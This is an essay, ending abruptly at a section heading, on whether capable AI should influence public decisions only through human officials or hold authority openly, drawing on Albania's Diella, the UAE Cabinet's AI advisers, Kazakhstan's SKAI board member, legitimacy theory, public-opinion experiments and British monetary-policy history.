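# Should Capable AI Advise Through Human Officials or Hold Authority Openly?

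## How an AI can influence a public decision

Governments, courts and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit, which company wins a contract or which patient a doctor should see first. Usually the software makes a recommendation and a person signs the decision. As AI systems become more capable, whoever sets up such an arrangement has to choose whether AI can affect collective decisions only through a person who signs them, or whether some AI systems can decide openly, under their own name.

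Suppose a city's housing office uses an AI system to recommend which tenants in arrears should lose their homes. The official is the human with the legal power to decide, in this case a civil servant and in others a minister, judge or doctor. The affected person is the one whose rights, money, liberty or health the decision touches, in this case the tenant. Formal authority is the legal right to make the decision, and real authority is actual control over what is decided, whoever signs. An official who reads every file and sometimes rejects the recommendation has both. If the official instead signs two hundred recommendations in a morning without opening a file, the formal authority remains, but whether a tenant loses their home depends on the software and the people who configured it.

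In fronted advice, an official announces and signs, as their own, a decision that an AI recommended, however much or little thought the official gave it. Fronted advice is disclosed if the tenant or the public can learn that an AI recommended the eviction, and undisclosed if they can't. Under open AI authority, the system's output takes effect as the decision, and the public knows that it does. The tenant's letter would name the system as the decider, and no official would have to approve the result, although a legislature that granted such a power could presumably take it back.

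Legitimacy can mean a body's right to decide for others (normative legitimacy) or people's belief that it has that right (perceived legitimacy). Tenants might trust a system that evicts people unlawfully, or distrust one that is lawful and accurate, and an opinion survey would measure only perceived legitimacy. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn the grounds of a decision, dispute them and have the decision changed. A right of appeal is worth little to a tenant if the appeal costs more than the arrears, or if the appeal body simply runs the same software again.

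### Control and visibility

Arrangements differ in whether the AI or a human controls the outcome, and in whether the public sees the AI's part. Control is a matter of degree. A rough test is to ask whether the decision would have changed if the AI had recommended something else, and whether it would have changed if the official had disagreed with the AI. The more often the first answer is yes and the second is no, the more the AI controls the outcome.

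| | The public sees the AI's part | The public does not see it |
|---|---|---|
| **A human controls the outcome** | Disclosed advice that the official weighs; an AI with a title and no power | Undisclosed advice that the official weighs |
| **The AI controls the outcome** | Open AI authority; disclosed advice that the official always approves | Undisclosed advice that the official always approves |

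AI advice delivered through a human official appears in every cell. An outsider can therefore infer very little about who made a decision from a human signature, and can't determine it from the AI's involvement either.

Visibility and control can occur separately because they have different causes. Visibility comes from announcements, titles and decrees, which a government can produce in a day without changing how an office handles its files. Control depends on who assembles the facts and drafts the options, how much time the official has, and what the official risks by disagreeing. Economists have also formally modelled how an adviser who knows more than the official tends to gain real authority. An AI can gain this control without publicity. A ranking tool in a procurement system, for example, can determine who wins most contracts before anyone outside the office has heard of it.

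Politics can widen the gap between an AI's public role and its actual influence. A government that wants to look modern has a reason to publicize an AI even if it decides nothing, while an agency that expects objections has a reason to keep quiet about one that decides a lot. Three governments have given AI systems public positions near the top of the state, and in all three cases it is much easier to confirm the system's title than to find out how much power it has.

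### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's president, Bajram Begaj, issued two decrees, one appointing the prime minister and the other the Council of Ministers. Both refer to a "virtual minister" of artificial intelligence named Diella. According to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), the passages make the prime minister responsible for setting Diella up and for its operation. The decrees therefore add to the prime minister's duties without giving the program any powers.

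Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the passages. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure, given the prime minister responsibilities found in neither the Constitution nor any law, and bypassed the rules for appointing ministers. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that this left the decrees in force.

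The court's statement, printed in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), calls the matter new and begins with a principle. The use of AI cannot alter the constitutional order of public powers, responsibility and accountability, and a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. The judges then asked whether they could hear the case at all. Article 131 of the Constitution lists what the court may review, and they found that none of the three possible routes was open:

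- The court may review normative acts, meaning general rules. These passages had legal effect for one person, the prime minister, and laid down no general rule.
- It may settle disputes over powers between branches of the state. The deputies were neither a party to such a dispute nor directly harmed by one, so they had no standing to raise it.
- It may examine the eligibility and appointment of constitutional office-holders. Whatever words the decrees used, the judges found no office-holder to examine.

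The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes passages in which the court describes Diella as an AI program without legal capacity, an instrument for processing data in public procurement. The court's reasoning is that the rules on who may be a minister therefore do not apply to Diella. It is not a ministry either, because a ministry has its own organisation, property and legal responsibility. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the contested passages as unconstitutional.

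The majority did not decide whether a president may include a virtual minister in a decree, because it held that nobody had brought that question in a form it could answer. The ruling therefore does not approve AI ministers. Its result is also slightly circular, since the appointment survived on the ground that no appointment had legally taken place.

The ruling establishes that Diella has no formal authority. Real authority over Albanian tenders depends on what the program does and how procurement staff use its output, and neither the ruling nor Diella's title depends on those facts. If staff accept its assessment of bids without checking it, the program and whoever configured it are choosing who gets public contracts, but if it only flags missing documents, it is choosing almost nothing.

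### The Emirati Cabinet's AI advisers

The United Arab Emirates has chosen a more modest title for its AI but perhaps a more ambitious use. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the boards of all federal entities and government companies, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*.

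On 2 September 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's official account, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, describes 32 specialised AI advisers that analyse the policies, laws and programmes coming before ministers. They estimate each item's financial, economic, social and environmental impact, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations based on an approved set of sources. They also follow up on decisions and their implementation around the clock, so they are involved both when ministers first read about a proposal and when they assess whether it worked.

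At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a separate system for issuing Cabinet decisions "within a governed framework", supported by the AI Advisor and by agentic AI (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). The stated aims are continuity of work and speed. The system could draft and circulate texts for ministers to approve between meetings, or it could issue a text unless a minister objects. The word "supported" suggests the first, but the announcement does not specify who must approve a decision before it is issued, and therefore who holds the real authority.

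The Emirati case also shows that "disclosed" can mean disclosing that an AI advises the government or disclosing what it advised in a particular case. Anyone can know that the Cabinet has 32 AI advisers, but the announcement includes a promise of confidentiality for the matters put before them and no promise to publish their recommendations. A company hit by a new regulation would know that an AI had probably assessed the regulation, but not whether the AI had been for or against it. Disclosing only the arrangement is much weaker, because an affected person needs to know the advice in the particular case to dispute a decision.

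### A board seat in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, is a holding company with $96 billion in assets. The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) presents an AI system called SKAI as a "digital independent member" of that board, with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and draws on the board's decisions since 2008.

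Putting an algorithm on a board was not quite new. Fergana News traces the idea to the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures, which gave a program called VITAL a vote on investments in 2014. It contrasts VITAL with Aiden Insight, an AI that an Abu Dhabi holding company admitted to its board as an observer without a vote. SKAI stands out for the size of the institution and the claim of a formal vote inside the state.

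Company law poses a problem for that claim. Within three months, Yersain Ospanov of the law firm Unicase pointed this out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), which quotes the rule that a member of a board of directors "may only be a natural person". The fund replied to an association of minority shareholders that its own special statute lets the sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov answers that this provision settles who elects directors but not who is eligible, which seems right on the wording quoted. A director also may not delegate the job, yet somebody has to upload SKAI's documents and sign its ballot when the board votes by post. Ospanov advised investors to get written assurances of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision in which SKAI took part.

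Descriptions of SKAI have become more cautious since its launch. Ospanov reports that the fund notified the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange of SKAI's election as an independent director. In the fund's annual report for 2025, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* gives that title to four humans and lists SKAI only as a member. In the sustainability report, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* does the same, counting eight members, four of them independent. This matters because only independent directors sit on the audit committee. By 2026 the state railway company was calling SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis" in the chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* of a draft document for a Hong Kong share listing.

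No vote by SKAI appears in the fund's or the government's accounts of its work. Its first meeting took place on 17 October 2025, the date on Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). In the government's account, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI did the work of a briefing officer, reporting that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge. The digitalisation appendix to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* mentions six board meetings and no votes. The report's attendance table shows SKAI present at six of a possible seven meetings but doesn't show how any member voted. Few boards publish individual votes, so the lack of a recorded vote is weak evidence that SKAI never cast one.

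The board met 21 times in 2025, but only five of those meetings were in person, so at least one of the six that SKAI is counted as attending must have been an absentee vote. Ospanov asked who would sign in such votes. Either someone submitted a ballot on SKAI's behalf or the fund counts participation in some other way.

Even if SKAI's vote were valid, it would be only one of eight. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never learn the wording. If that is right, the staff who write the prompts hold some of whatever real authority SKAI has.

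The fund's less conspicuous software may matter more. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* reports that more than 35 AI agents, none with a board seat, already work in areas including procurement, finance, hiring and investment. The fund plans to extend them to the companies it owns, and within two years it wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions. "Support" could mean anything from looking up a regulation to picking the winning supplier, so the figure doesn't show how much control AI would have. But if AI comes to steer the fund, it seems more likely to do so through procurement files than in the boardroom. The boardroom itself may change soon. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 President Tokayev criticised the fund's ineffective boards and ordered a package of reforms within a month.

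### For and against the human signature

The case for human intermediaries starts from the fact that public decisions bind people who never agreed to them. Those people can reasonably demand a decision-maker they can question, sue, dismiss or vote out, and who has something to lose by deciding badly. An AI does not have an office or reputation at stake as an official does. One flaw in a widely used system can affect thousands of cases before anyone notices, and an official with the power to refuse can stop such an error. Leaving that power with human officials also keeps the arrangement reversible, because a government can drop an adviser far more easily than it can remove an authority that its courts and agencies have come to depend on.

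The opposing argument is that an official's signature can mislead the public about who made the decision. If the AI knows more than the official, and the official nearly always follows its advice, the signature adds no judgment. The tenant has to argue with an official who cannot explain the decision, while the people who configured the system never appear. The official takes the blame for a recommendation they had no way to check. When the official does depart from the advice, the decision may get worse. If the AI decides under its own name, outsiders can measure its errors, a tribunal can hear appeals against it, and a legislature that dislikes the results knows which power to withdraw.

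## What a human decision-maker adds to legitimacy

A tenant whom an AI has marked for eviction might want a human involved for different reasons. The human might catch a mistake or be someone to blame, or the tenant might feel it is wrong for a machine to take away a home. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that lawmakers who require a human in an automated process rarely explain what they want that human to do. They list nine possible roles. The human may correct the system's errors, take over when it breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or carry the liability. The human may also show that somebody did something about the risk, slow the process down, preserve a job, or connect the system to its users.

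A human decision-maker's most familiar role is to correct errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and then take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases a human had reviewed. An error rate of 44% is still terrible, and human review may not explain the whole gap, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others.

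But the accuracy argument no longer holds once an AI makes fewer mistakes alone than with an official correcting it. Five other arguments for a human decider, based on authorization, reasons, punishment, respect and friction, could still hold. Each might require a human to make every decision, or it might require only that humans authorize the system, review its work and be able to withdraw it. Only the stricter requirement rules out open AI authority.

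### Authorization

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks whether power serves justified ends, whether its holders follow proper procedures, and whether they are entitled to hold it. Meeting the first two standards doesn't guarantee meeting the third. A volunteer who evicted the right tenants and followed the housing code would still have no right to evict them. For Lazar, the right to govern comes from democratic authorization, which gives the people subject to power control over those who hold it. If an unauthorized body evicts a tenant who ought to have been evicted anyway, Lazar thinks that the tenant may have no valid complaint but that everyone else does, because they have a collective right to determine who exercises power over them.

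Very few of the officials who decide individual cases have stood for election. An elected council, for example, appoints a director, who hires the housing staff, and their authority comes from that chain of appointments. So the fact that nobody voted for an AI can't be an objection to it. A legislature could presumably authorize an AI system by statute, much as it creates an agency.

Lazar also requires authorization to be public, a condition that matters more here. In his example, a town decides to deputize 100 residents as litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. The next day the constables start giving orders, but none can show that they have the right to. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give them authority and failed.

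Undisclosed AI advice given through an official looks like a similar failure. The public authorized the official to exercise judgment, and if the software determines the outcome, the official isn't doing that. A system that decides openly under a published statute would do better on this test.

The statute would also have to cover the supplier's control over the software. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind a risk-assessment tool used in American bail decisions can affect cases in many jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, no individual could do that without going through legislatures or courts. If a law authorizes "the system" but leaves its supplier free to change the system's aims, the person with the most control has no authorization.

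### Reasons the decider can defend

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) is the best-known argument that government by algorithm threatens legitimacy even when it works. Danaher uses "algocracy" for any system in which algorithms organize the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. He argues that people must be able to take part in and understand a procedure for it to be legitimate, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both.

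Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so books end up beside kitchen appliances. The method is efficient and its purpose is easy to understand, but no worker can find anything without the software's directions. He fears that a series of sensible improvements could make public administration just as dependent on software.

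Danaher thinks people must be able to scrutinize the factors the system uses, although they needn't follow every technical detail. Telling the tenant that it identifies households unlikely to repay isn't enough. He also doubts that human review solves this. If the system's workings are beyond human understanding, the reviewer can't assess them either. If only a few specialists can understand them, everyone else has to take their word, and power moves to a technical elite.

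This argument counts against fronted advice more than it first appears to, because an official can give reasons only if they have some. Crootof and colleagues warn that a human who doesn't understand the basis of a recommendation can offer little more than a rationalization after the fact. If an official writes "no realistic prospect of clearing the arrears" beneath a recommendation they never examined, the tenant may spend weeks disputing that reason when the AI picked them for another. Human experts have a version of this problem too because, as Danaher concedes, they often know more than they can articulate.

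Lazar thinks the duty to explain is owed mainly to the political community, and that those in power can meet it by being able to explain their decisions when called on, without explaining every one. Depending on the stakes, an account of the decision system as a whole is sometimes enough. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests that where nobody can explain each output, an agency could publish stable principles for the system, send a short letter of reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer to review decisions and respond substantively.

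None of that requires a human to decide every case, but it does require people who understand the system well enough to explain it and someone who will deal with individual challenges. For an eviction, I doubt a general account of the system could ever be enough, because the tenant needs to know what counted against them in particular. Language models can now write a tenant that explanation in seconds, but a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation.

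### Someone who can be punished or removed

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that public administration depends on officials having something to lose. A government can direct officials because they respond to reward and penalty, and software doesn't respond in the relevant way. Schmitz and Bryson therefore want every chain of responsibility to run through humans and end with elected representatives.

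Such a chain needs a human wherever somebody exercises control, but it doesn't need a human signature on every file. If the housing system evicts the wrong people, the director who bought it, set its thresholds and ignored the complaints is a much better target for punishment than a clerk who had to approve two hundred files in a morning. A penalty can improve decisions only if it falls on someone who could have made them differently. Albania's decrees at least follow this pattern, since they make the prime minister responsible for Diella's operation.

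When one director answers for ten thousand decisions, each family loses an official who has to answer for its particular case. The director will be judged on averages, and may reasonably consider a year with a hundred wrongful evictions a good one. Individual review on request would restore some of this accountability, but only for the tenants who ask.

### Respect for the affected person

Some people hold that it is degrading for a machine to make an important decision about a person, however good the decision is, because it reduces the person to their data. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of this argument. In the strong form, having a human decide is itself a sign of respect. In the weak form, a human decider matters because of what they do, such as considering unusual circumstances or giving the affected person a chance to be heard.

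The weak form doesn't require a human to make every decision. For example, a tenant could receive an automated decision and have the right to put their case to a person before it affected their home. Under the strong form, a human must make the decision, at least when the stakes are high, even if an automated decision would be accurate, well explained and open to appeal.

I find the strong form hard to accept as a general rule. Its objection to the machine applies equally to an official who signs without opening the file, so it doesn't support most AI advice issued through officials. Humans can also degrade one another, and a tenant whom a housing officer has treated with contempt may not feel that dealing with a human helped. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, but notes that programmers can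 build the same bias into the software.

The case for a human decision-maker is more persuasive when the decision is to imprison someone or take away their children. Many people would want to be judged by someone who understands from the inside what such a loss is like. I don't think they're confused to want this, even though it's hard to describe as a function that a better machine could perform.

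### Officials who can refuse or delay

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), the law professor Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracies depend on bureaucratic friction, which reformers usually want to remove. Officials talk back to their superiors, demand justifications and drag their feet over orders they oppose, and this protects the public from hasty or tyrannical uses of power. Livermore reserves the term "algocracy" for algorithms that support human institutions of this kind, and uses "algoarchy" for what results when the places where people could resist are gone. Workers alone in cubicles clicking "approve" would not prevent algoarchy, because they have only formal control.

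Friction depends on having many people with some independence, spread through the institution and close enough to the cases to see what is happening. A human who authorizes, reviews and can revoke the system is not enough to provide it, because that human may be the minister whose orders the officials would have resisted. The officials don't have to make every decision. A housing office might let any caseworker suspend an eviction for a month by giving written reasons, and leave the other decisions to the system.

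Schmitz and Bryson also argue that officials' different moral outlooks correct and complement one another as they interpret vague instructions, question orders or blow the whistle. More computing power, in their view, can't replace that variety and may well reduce it. They worry that a bureaucracy without such variety would be less able to resist even a lawfully elected government's turn to extreme policies.

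Language models decline some requests, so Livermore's claim that an algorithm "will always salute sharply" and carry out its orders is no longer quite right. But the developer, and perhaps the government that buys the model, can change what it declines. Ten thousand copies of one model would also tend to refuse or comply together, unlike ten thousand officials.

Friction can also serve bad causes. For decades, local registrars in the American South used their discretion to keep Black citizens from voting. Livermore allows that it may be reasonable to rely more on algorithms in Albania's corrupt procurement system, though he adds that discretion over contracts also lets communities outside the governing coalition build some power. The argument for friction seems strongest where a government could turn a system against many people at once, as in policing, deportation or the withdrawal of benefits,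 but it is weak for tasks such as checking whether a bid arrived before the deadline.

### If the AI decides better

The argument so far assumes that a human decision can be worth having even when it is worse than an AI's. The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority challenges that assumption. For Raz, the usual way to justify an authority is to show that people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A ship's captain in a strange harbour, for example, has reason to avoid the rocks and will avoid them more reliably by following the harbour pilot. The captain should also let the pilot's instruction replace their own estimate of the channel, because weighing the two against each other would bring back the errors the pilot was there to prevent.

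That account does not obviously require the pilot to be human. The housing official has a legal duty to evict only tenants who meet the legal test. Suppose the AI applies the test correctly in 97 cases out of 100, and the official overrides it in ten, correcting two mistakes and reversing eight correct decisions. Nine households now receive the wrong decision instead of three. Anyone who defends this arrangement owes the additional six an explanation of why an official's exercise of judgment justifies those errors.

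I think this is the most serious objection to requiring a human decision in every case, and appeals to tradition don't answer it. Raz's account has limits, though. It applies to one subject and one person at a time, so an AI excellent at assessing arrears may have no claim to deference on whether a tenant is fleeing a violent partner. Raz also makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious one, and a community's choice of its own housing policy may be another. And even if the official ought to defer to the AI in order to apply the law correctly, it doesn't follow that the tenant must accept the AI's authority, because the tenant is entitled to ask who gave anyone the right to apply the law.

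The political philosopher David Estlund rejects "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable, because knowing what should be done doesn't give someone the right to rule. In Danaher's reconstruction, the argument for epistocracy is that some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produced them, and some people are better at recognizing those outcomes, so giving these people power would make decisions more legitimate. Estlund can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion, because people who live under coercive power are owed a justification that they could accept from any reasonable point of view. They can reasonably reject a proposed set of experts, even a good one, if they suspect it of biases that nobody has yet identified.

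Danaher extends the worry from experts to algorithms, and it does seem to apply to them. To say that an AI makes better eviction decisions, someone must first choose what counts as better. It could mean less unpaid rent, fewer homeless children or more equal treatment, and reasonable people rank these differently. Estlund's reply is much weaker on narrower questions, such as whether last month's payment arrived, because they leave little room for that kind of disagreement.

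Estlund denies that competence alone confers authority, which does not imply that the decider must be human. If an elected legislature chooses the standard, publishes it, gives the AI limited power and can take that power back, the AI's authority comes from the legislature. An official who always defers to an AI because it knows more, when no one has agreed to this, is much closer to what Estlund objects to.

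Danaher would be harder to satisfy, because a properly authorized system can still be incomprehensible. But he doesn't recommend dismantling such systems, because he thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and outcomes, so a gain in accuracy or fairness can help offset a loss of comprehension. He is pessimistic about achieving such gains while keeping the systems comprehensible.

The power to take authority back from an AI may also be weaker than it looks. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that governments can become dependent on AI as they lose the staff who used to do the work. A legislature may still have the legal right to switch the system off when no one else can run the housing office. Revocation may therefore not work as a safeguard unless the government keeps people who could take over the cases.

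### What people accept

Surveys can at least show which arrangements people are likely to put up with, and a government that ignores this may end up with a system it can't use. But most of the experiments ask people to read about an arrangement and rate it, so they measure first impressions of a description.

In 2020 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich published an influential early experiment comparing human decisions, decisions by AI alone and a mixture of the two. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that participants consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate, and that AI fared better when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them.

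Newer work suggests that adding AI advice to a human decision reduces its perceived legitimacy only slightly. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about choosing sites for wind turbines. Participants read that either an AI or a citizens' council had proposed the sites, which a human regulator had to approve in both cases. On a five-point scale, people rated their chance to influence the process 0.23 points higher with the citizens' council. Ratings of the procedure's fairness differed by about 0.01 points, and people's expectations that the process would achieve its goals and their acceptance of the decision did not differ significantly.

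Even that small gap may have little to do with AI. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that a citizens' council gives residents a visible way to take part, which ordinary planning procedures often lack. The AI never decided alone in the experiment, so the results can't show how much the regulator's approval mattered to participants. Telling half of the participants that energy supply was a matter of national security made no detectable difference.

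The same article mentions a German survey in which only about 15% of respondents favoured using AI in political decisions. People seem to dislike the general idea much more than a specific proposal in which a regulator makes the final decision. Participants who already trusted AI or politicians also gave higher ratings. This fits a Thai survey, included in the 2025 review, which found that trust in government AI depended largely on trust in the government.

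To test what happens when people learn more, Wuttke and colleagues showed 1,201 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail assessments. In some, humans did the work, while in others AI did routine tasks with clear benefits. A further set described the benefits but also included one drawback: the government could no longer manage without the AI, people could not properly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

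| What participants read | Effect compared with the all-human description (seven-point scales) |
|---|---|
| AI with its benefits | Trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71; the feeling of losing control rose by 0.36 |
| AI with its benefits and one drawback | Trust in government fell; the feeling of losing control rose from 4.14 to between 5.36 and 5.43 |

So people can trust a government more for using AI while feeling that they have less control over it. After reading about a drawback of AI, between 66% and 71% of participants wanted the state to use less of it. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that the success of AI in government could undermine support for it, because wider use makes its problems better known. That may be right, but the comparison was somewhat lopsided because no participants read about the drawbacks of human officials, who can also be impossible to challenge or understand.

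A much larger experiment suggests that this would matter. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey of more than 11,000 people in eight European countries, led by Florian Stoeckel. Researchers asked participants how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from human recruiters and from AI in public-sector hiring, and varied the order of the questions. People who considered AI first worried more about human recruiters. People who considered human recruiters first worried less about AI. The university's account gives no effect sizes, but the results suggest that the public may favor human deciders partly because people haven't compared them with AI.

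People may care less about who makes a decision than about where its data came from. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which legal decisions seemed less legitimate as AI played a larger part, but it mattered far more whether the data had been collected for that decision or bought from a third party. A housing office worried about public acceptance might do better to stop using commercial data than to require another official's signature.

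### The penalty for admitting it

An official who uses AI has to decide whether to mention it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in 2025 that, across thirteen experiments, people trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who didn't. Trust was lower whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and lower still when someone else exposed the use of AI.

Knowing that a machine is acting can change how people respond, even when it performs well. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which people repeatedly played a game that rewards mutual cooperation but tempts each player to cheat. The researchers paired them with a human or a bot and sometimes lied about which it was. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants learned they were bots. A game with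 a bot is very different from a letter from the housing office, but in both cases a person may respond worse to an identical action because of who or what performed it.

Officials have a reason to hide an AI's part in a decision, because disclosing it reduces trust in them. Suppose disclosure reduces trust by *d*, being found out reduces it by a larger amount *e*, and the chance of being found out is *p*. Hiding the AI's part then reduces trust by *p* × *e* on average, so an official who cares only about trust will hide it whenever *p* is less than *d*/*e*. If exposure is twice as damaging as disclosure, for example, the official will hide it as long as the chance of exposure is below one half.

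That chance is often low. Schneier and Sanders (2025) note in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that a judge can consult an AI while drafting an opinion and may have no obligation to disclose it. They also report that a fifth of state legislative staff in the United States said they were using AI by the end of 2024. Under voluntary disclosure, an official who discloses AI use looks worse than a colleague who uses the same tool and says nothing. A compulsory rule with audits would stop secrecy from being an advantage, though Schilke and Reimann's evidence suggests that the penalty for disclosure would remain.

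Wuttke and colleagues found that trust rose when people read about AI together with its benefits, which complicates this a little. It may be safer for a government to announce a useful system than for an individual official to admit having used AI. If so, governments would likely publicize their AI systems but stay silent about the role of AI in particular cases, which is roughly how the Emirati arrangement works.

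### Appearance and entitlement

A decision can become more acceptable without anyone gaining more power over it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewed people about their experiences of a policy issue and displayed those experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. In an experiment, all 181 participants faced a decision that went against their stated preference. Those who explored the display rated the decision as more legitimate and reported more trust and understanding.

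This could be a real improvement. People accept losing a vote more easily when they understand why others wanted the opposite, and democracies need people who can lose without concluding that they were cheated. But the same technique could soothe people who have good reason to object. Perceived legitimacy rises in both cases, so the ratings can't be used to tell them apart.

A human signature is ambiguous in the same way. Crootof and colleagues think involving a human could make a decision seem more legitimate whether or not that person's explanation is accurate. They cite Ben Green's argument that requiring human oversight can make faulty government algorithms look respectable without fixing them. The wind-turbine experiment illustrates how this might happen. Participants read that a regulator had to approve the AI's proposals, but they couldn't know whether the regulator would study the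 sites or just sign the list. A housing office that put an official's name on every eviction letter might well get better ratings too, even if nobody had opened the files.

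## What expert agencies show about advising and deciding

Governments have long had to choose between taking experts' advice and letting experts decide. British interest rates are the most useful case because Britain tried both arrangements in turn, with the same central bank and almost the same goal. In American drug approval, outside experts vote in public and an agency decides. During the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers said they were following scientific advice that the public could not read at first.

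### British interest rates before May 1997

In September 1992 Britain left the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which had tied the pound to other European currencies. A few weeks later the chancellor (finance minister), Norman Lamont, announced an inflation target instead. *Part VI. United Kingdom* (1997), a study in the New York Federal Reserve's policy journal, describes the system that followed. The chancellor set interest rates after a monthly meeting with the governor of the Bank of England, who advised him. The Bank also published its own inflation forecast every quarter, and from August 1993 the Treasury received it only once the text was final, so ministers could not edit it.

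In April 1994 Lamont's successor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that the minutes of these meetings would come out about two weeks after the following meeting, according to Hansard's *Bank of England Governor*. That cut the delay from thirty years to six weeks. The Independent's *Bank wins victory for openness* reported that the first batch showed Clarke had lowered rates in February although the governor, Eddie George, thought this risked higher inflation. Soon afterwards The Independent's *The Threadneedle Street stitchup* argued that publication had given the Bank a form of independence, because it was now "almost inconceivable" that a chancellor would force through a cut the governor opposed.

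Clarke forced one through two years later. He also refused several requests for a rise. In *Governor leads Chancellor by two goals to one*, Davies (1996) picked out the first three disputes below as significant.

| When | Governor's advice | Chancellor's decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | Keep the rate at 5.5% | Cut it to 5.25% | Growth rose above 4%, and Clarke raised the rate by half a point in September |
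| May 1995 | Raise it from 6.75% to 7.25% | No change | Growth slowed and George dropped the request, but inflation stayed above target |
| June 1996 | Keep it at 6% | Cut it to 5.75% | Clarke reversed the cut in October |
| Winter 1996–97 | Raise it from 6% | No change | The next chancellor raised it in May 1997 |

The exact number of disputes depends on what counts as one. The Independent's *Clarke and George at odds over last base cut* adds one over a rate cut in January 1996. In spring 1997, the newspaper reported that George had probably asked for a rate rise every month since November. Most economists expected Clarke to refuse again because an election was close.

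Davies judged that the governor, George, was right in the first and third disputes and, rather grudgingly, that Clarke was right in the second. In 1995 Clarke had been right that the economy was slowing, but George had been asked a narrower question, whether inflation would hit 2.5%, and eighteen months later inflation was still too high. Davies suspected that commentators sided with Clarke because few of them wanted to give up any growth to meet the target.

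Clarke gave reasons for overruling George. In 1994 he complained that his advisers too often erred on the side of caution, and in 1995 he said a rise would depress an economy that was already slowing. But unlike the Bank, he did not publish a full forecast. *Part VI. United Kingdom* points out that nobody could therefore tell whether he thought the Bank had misread the economy or whether he was willing to accept more inflation in exchange for growth. Other economists can check the first reason against the data, while the second is a political choice that voters might want to know about.

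Cobham, Papadopoulos and Zis (2004), in *The Cost of Political Intervention in Monetary Policy*, built an index of how far the two men agreed and compared it with the gap between long-term British and German interest rates, a rough measure of trust in British policy. The gap moved with the index, which suggests that a public overruling lost the chancellor some credibility with investors. They found no such link with American rates, so the evidence isn't strong.

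Publication was risky for the adviser too. George's predecessor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, had said the forecasts would "put the Bank's professional competence on the line". After the 1995 dispute, The Independent's *No big gestures please, Ken* judged that being both ignored and wrong had hurt George's credibility, and warned that he would be tempted to tone down his advice. Having a reputation to lose gives an adviser reason to be careful, but also to avoid saying anything that might later look foolish.

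### After the Bank received the power to decide

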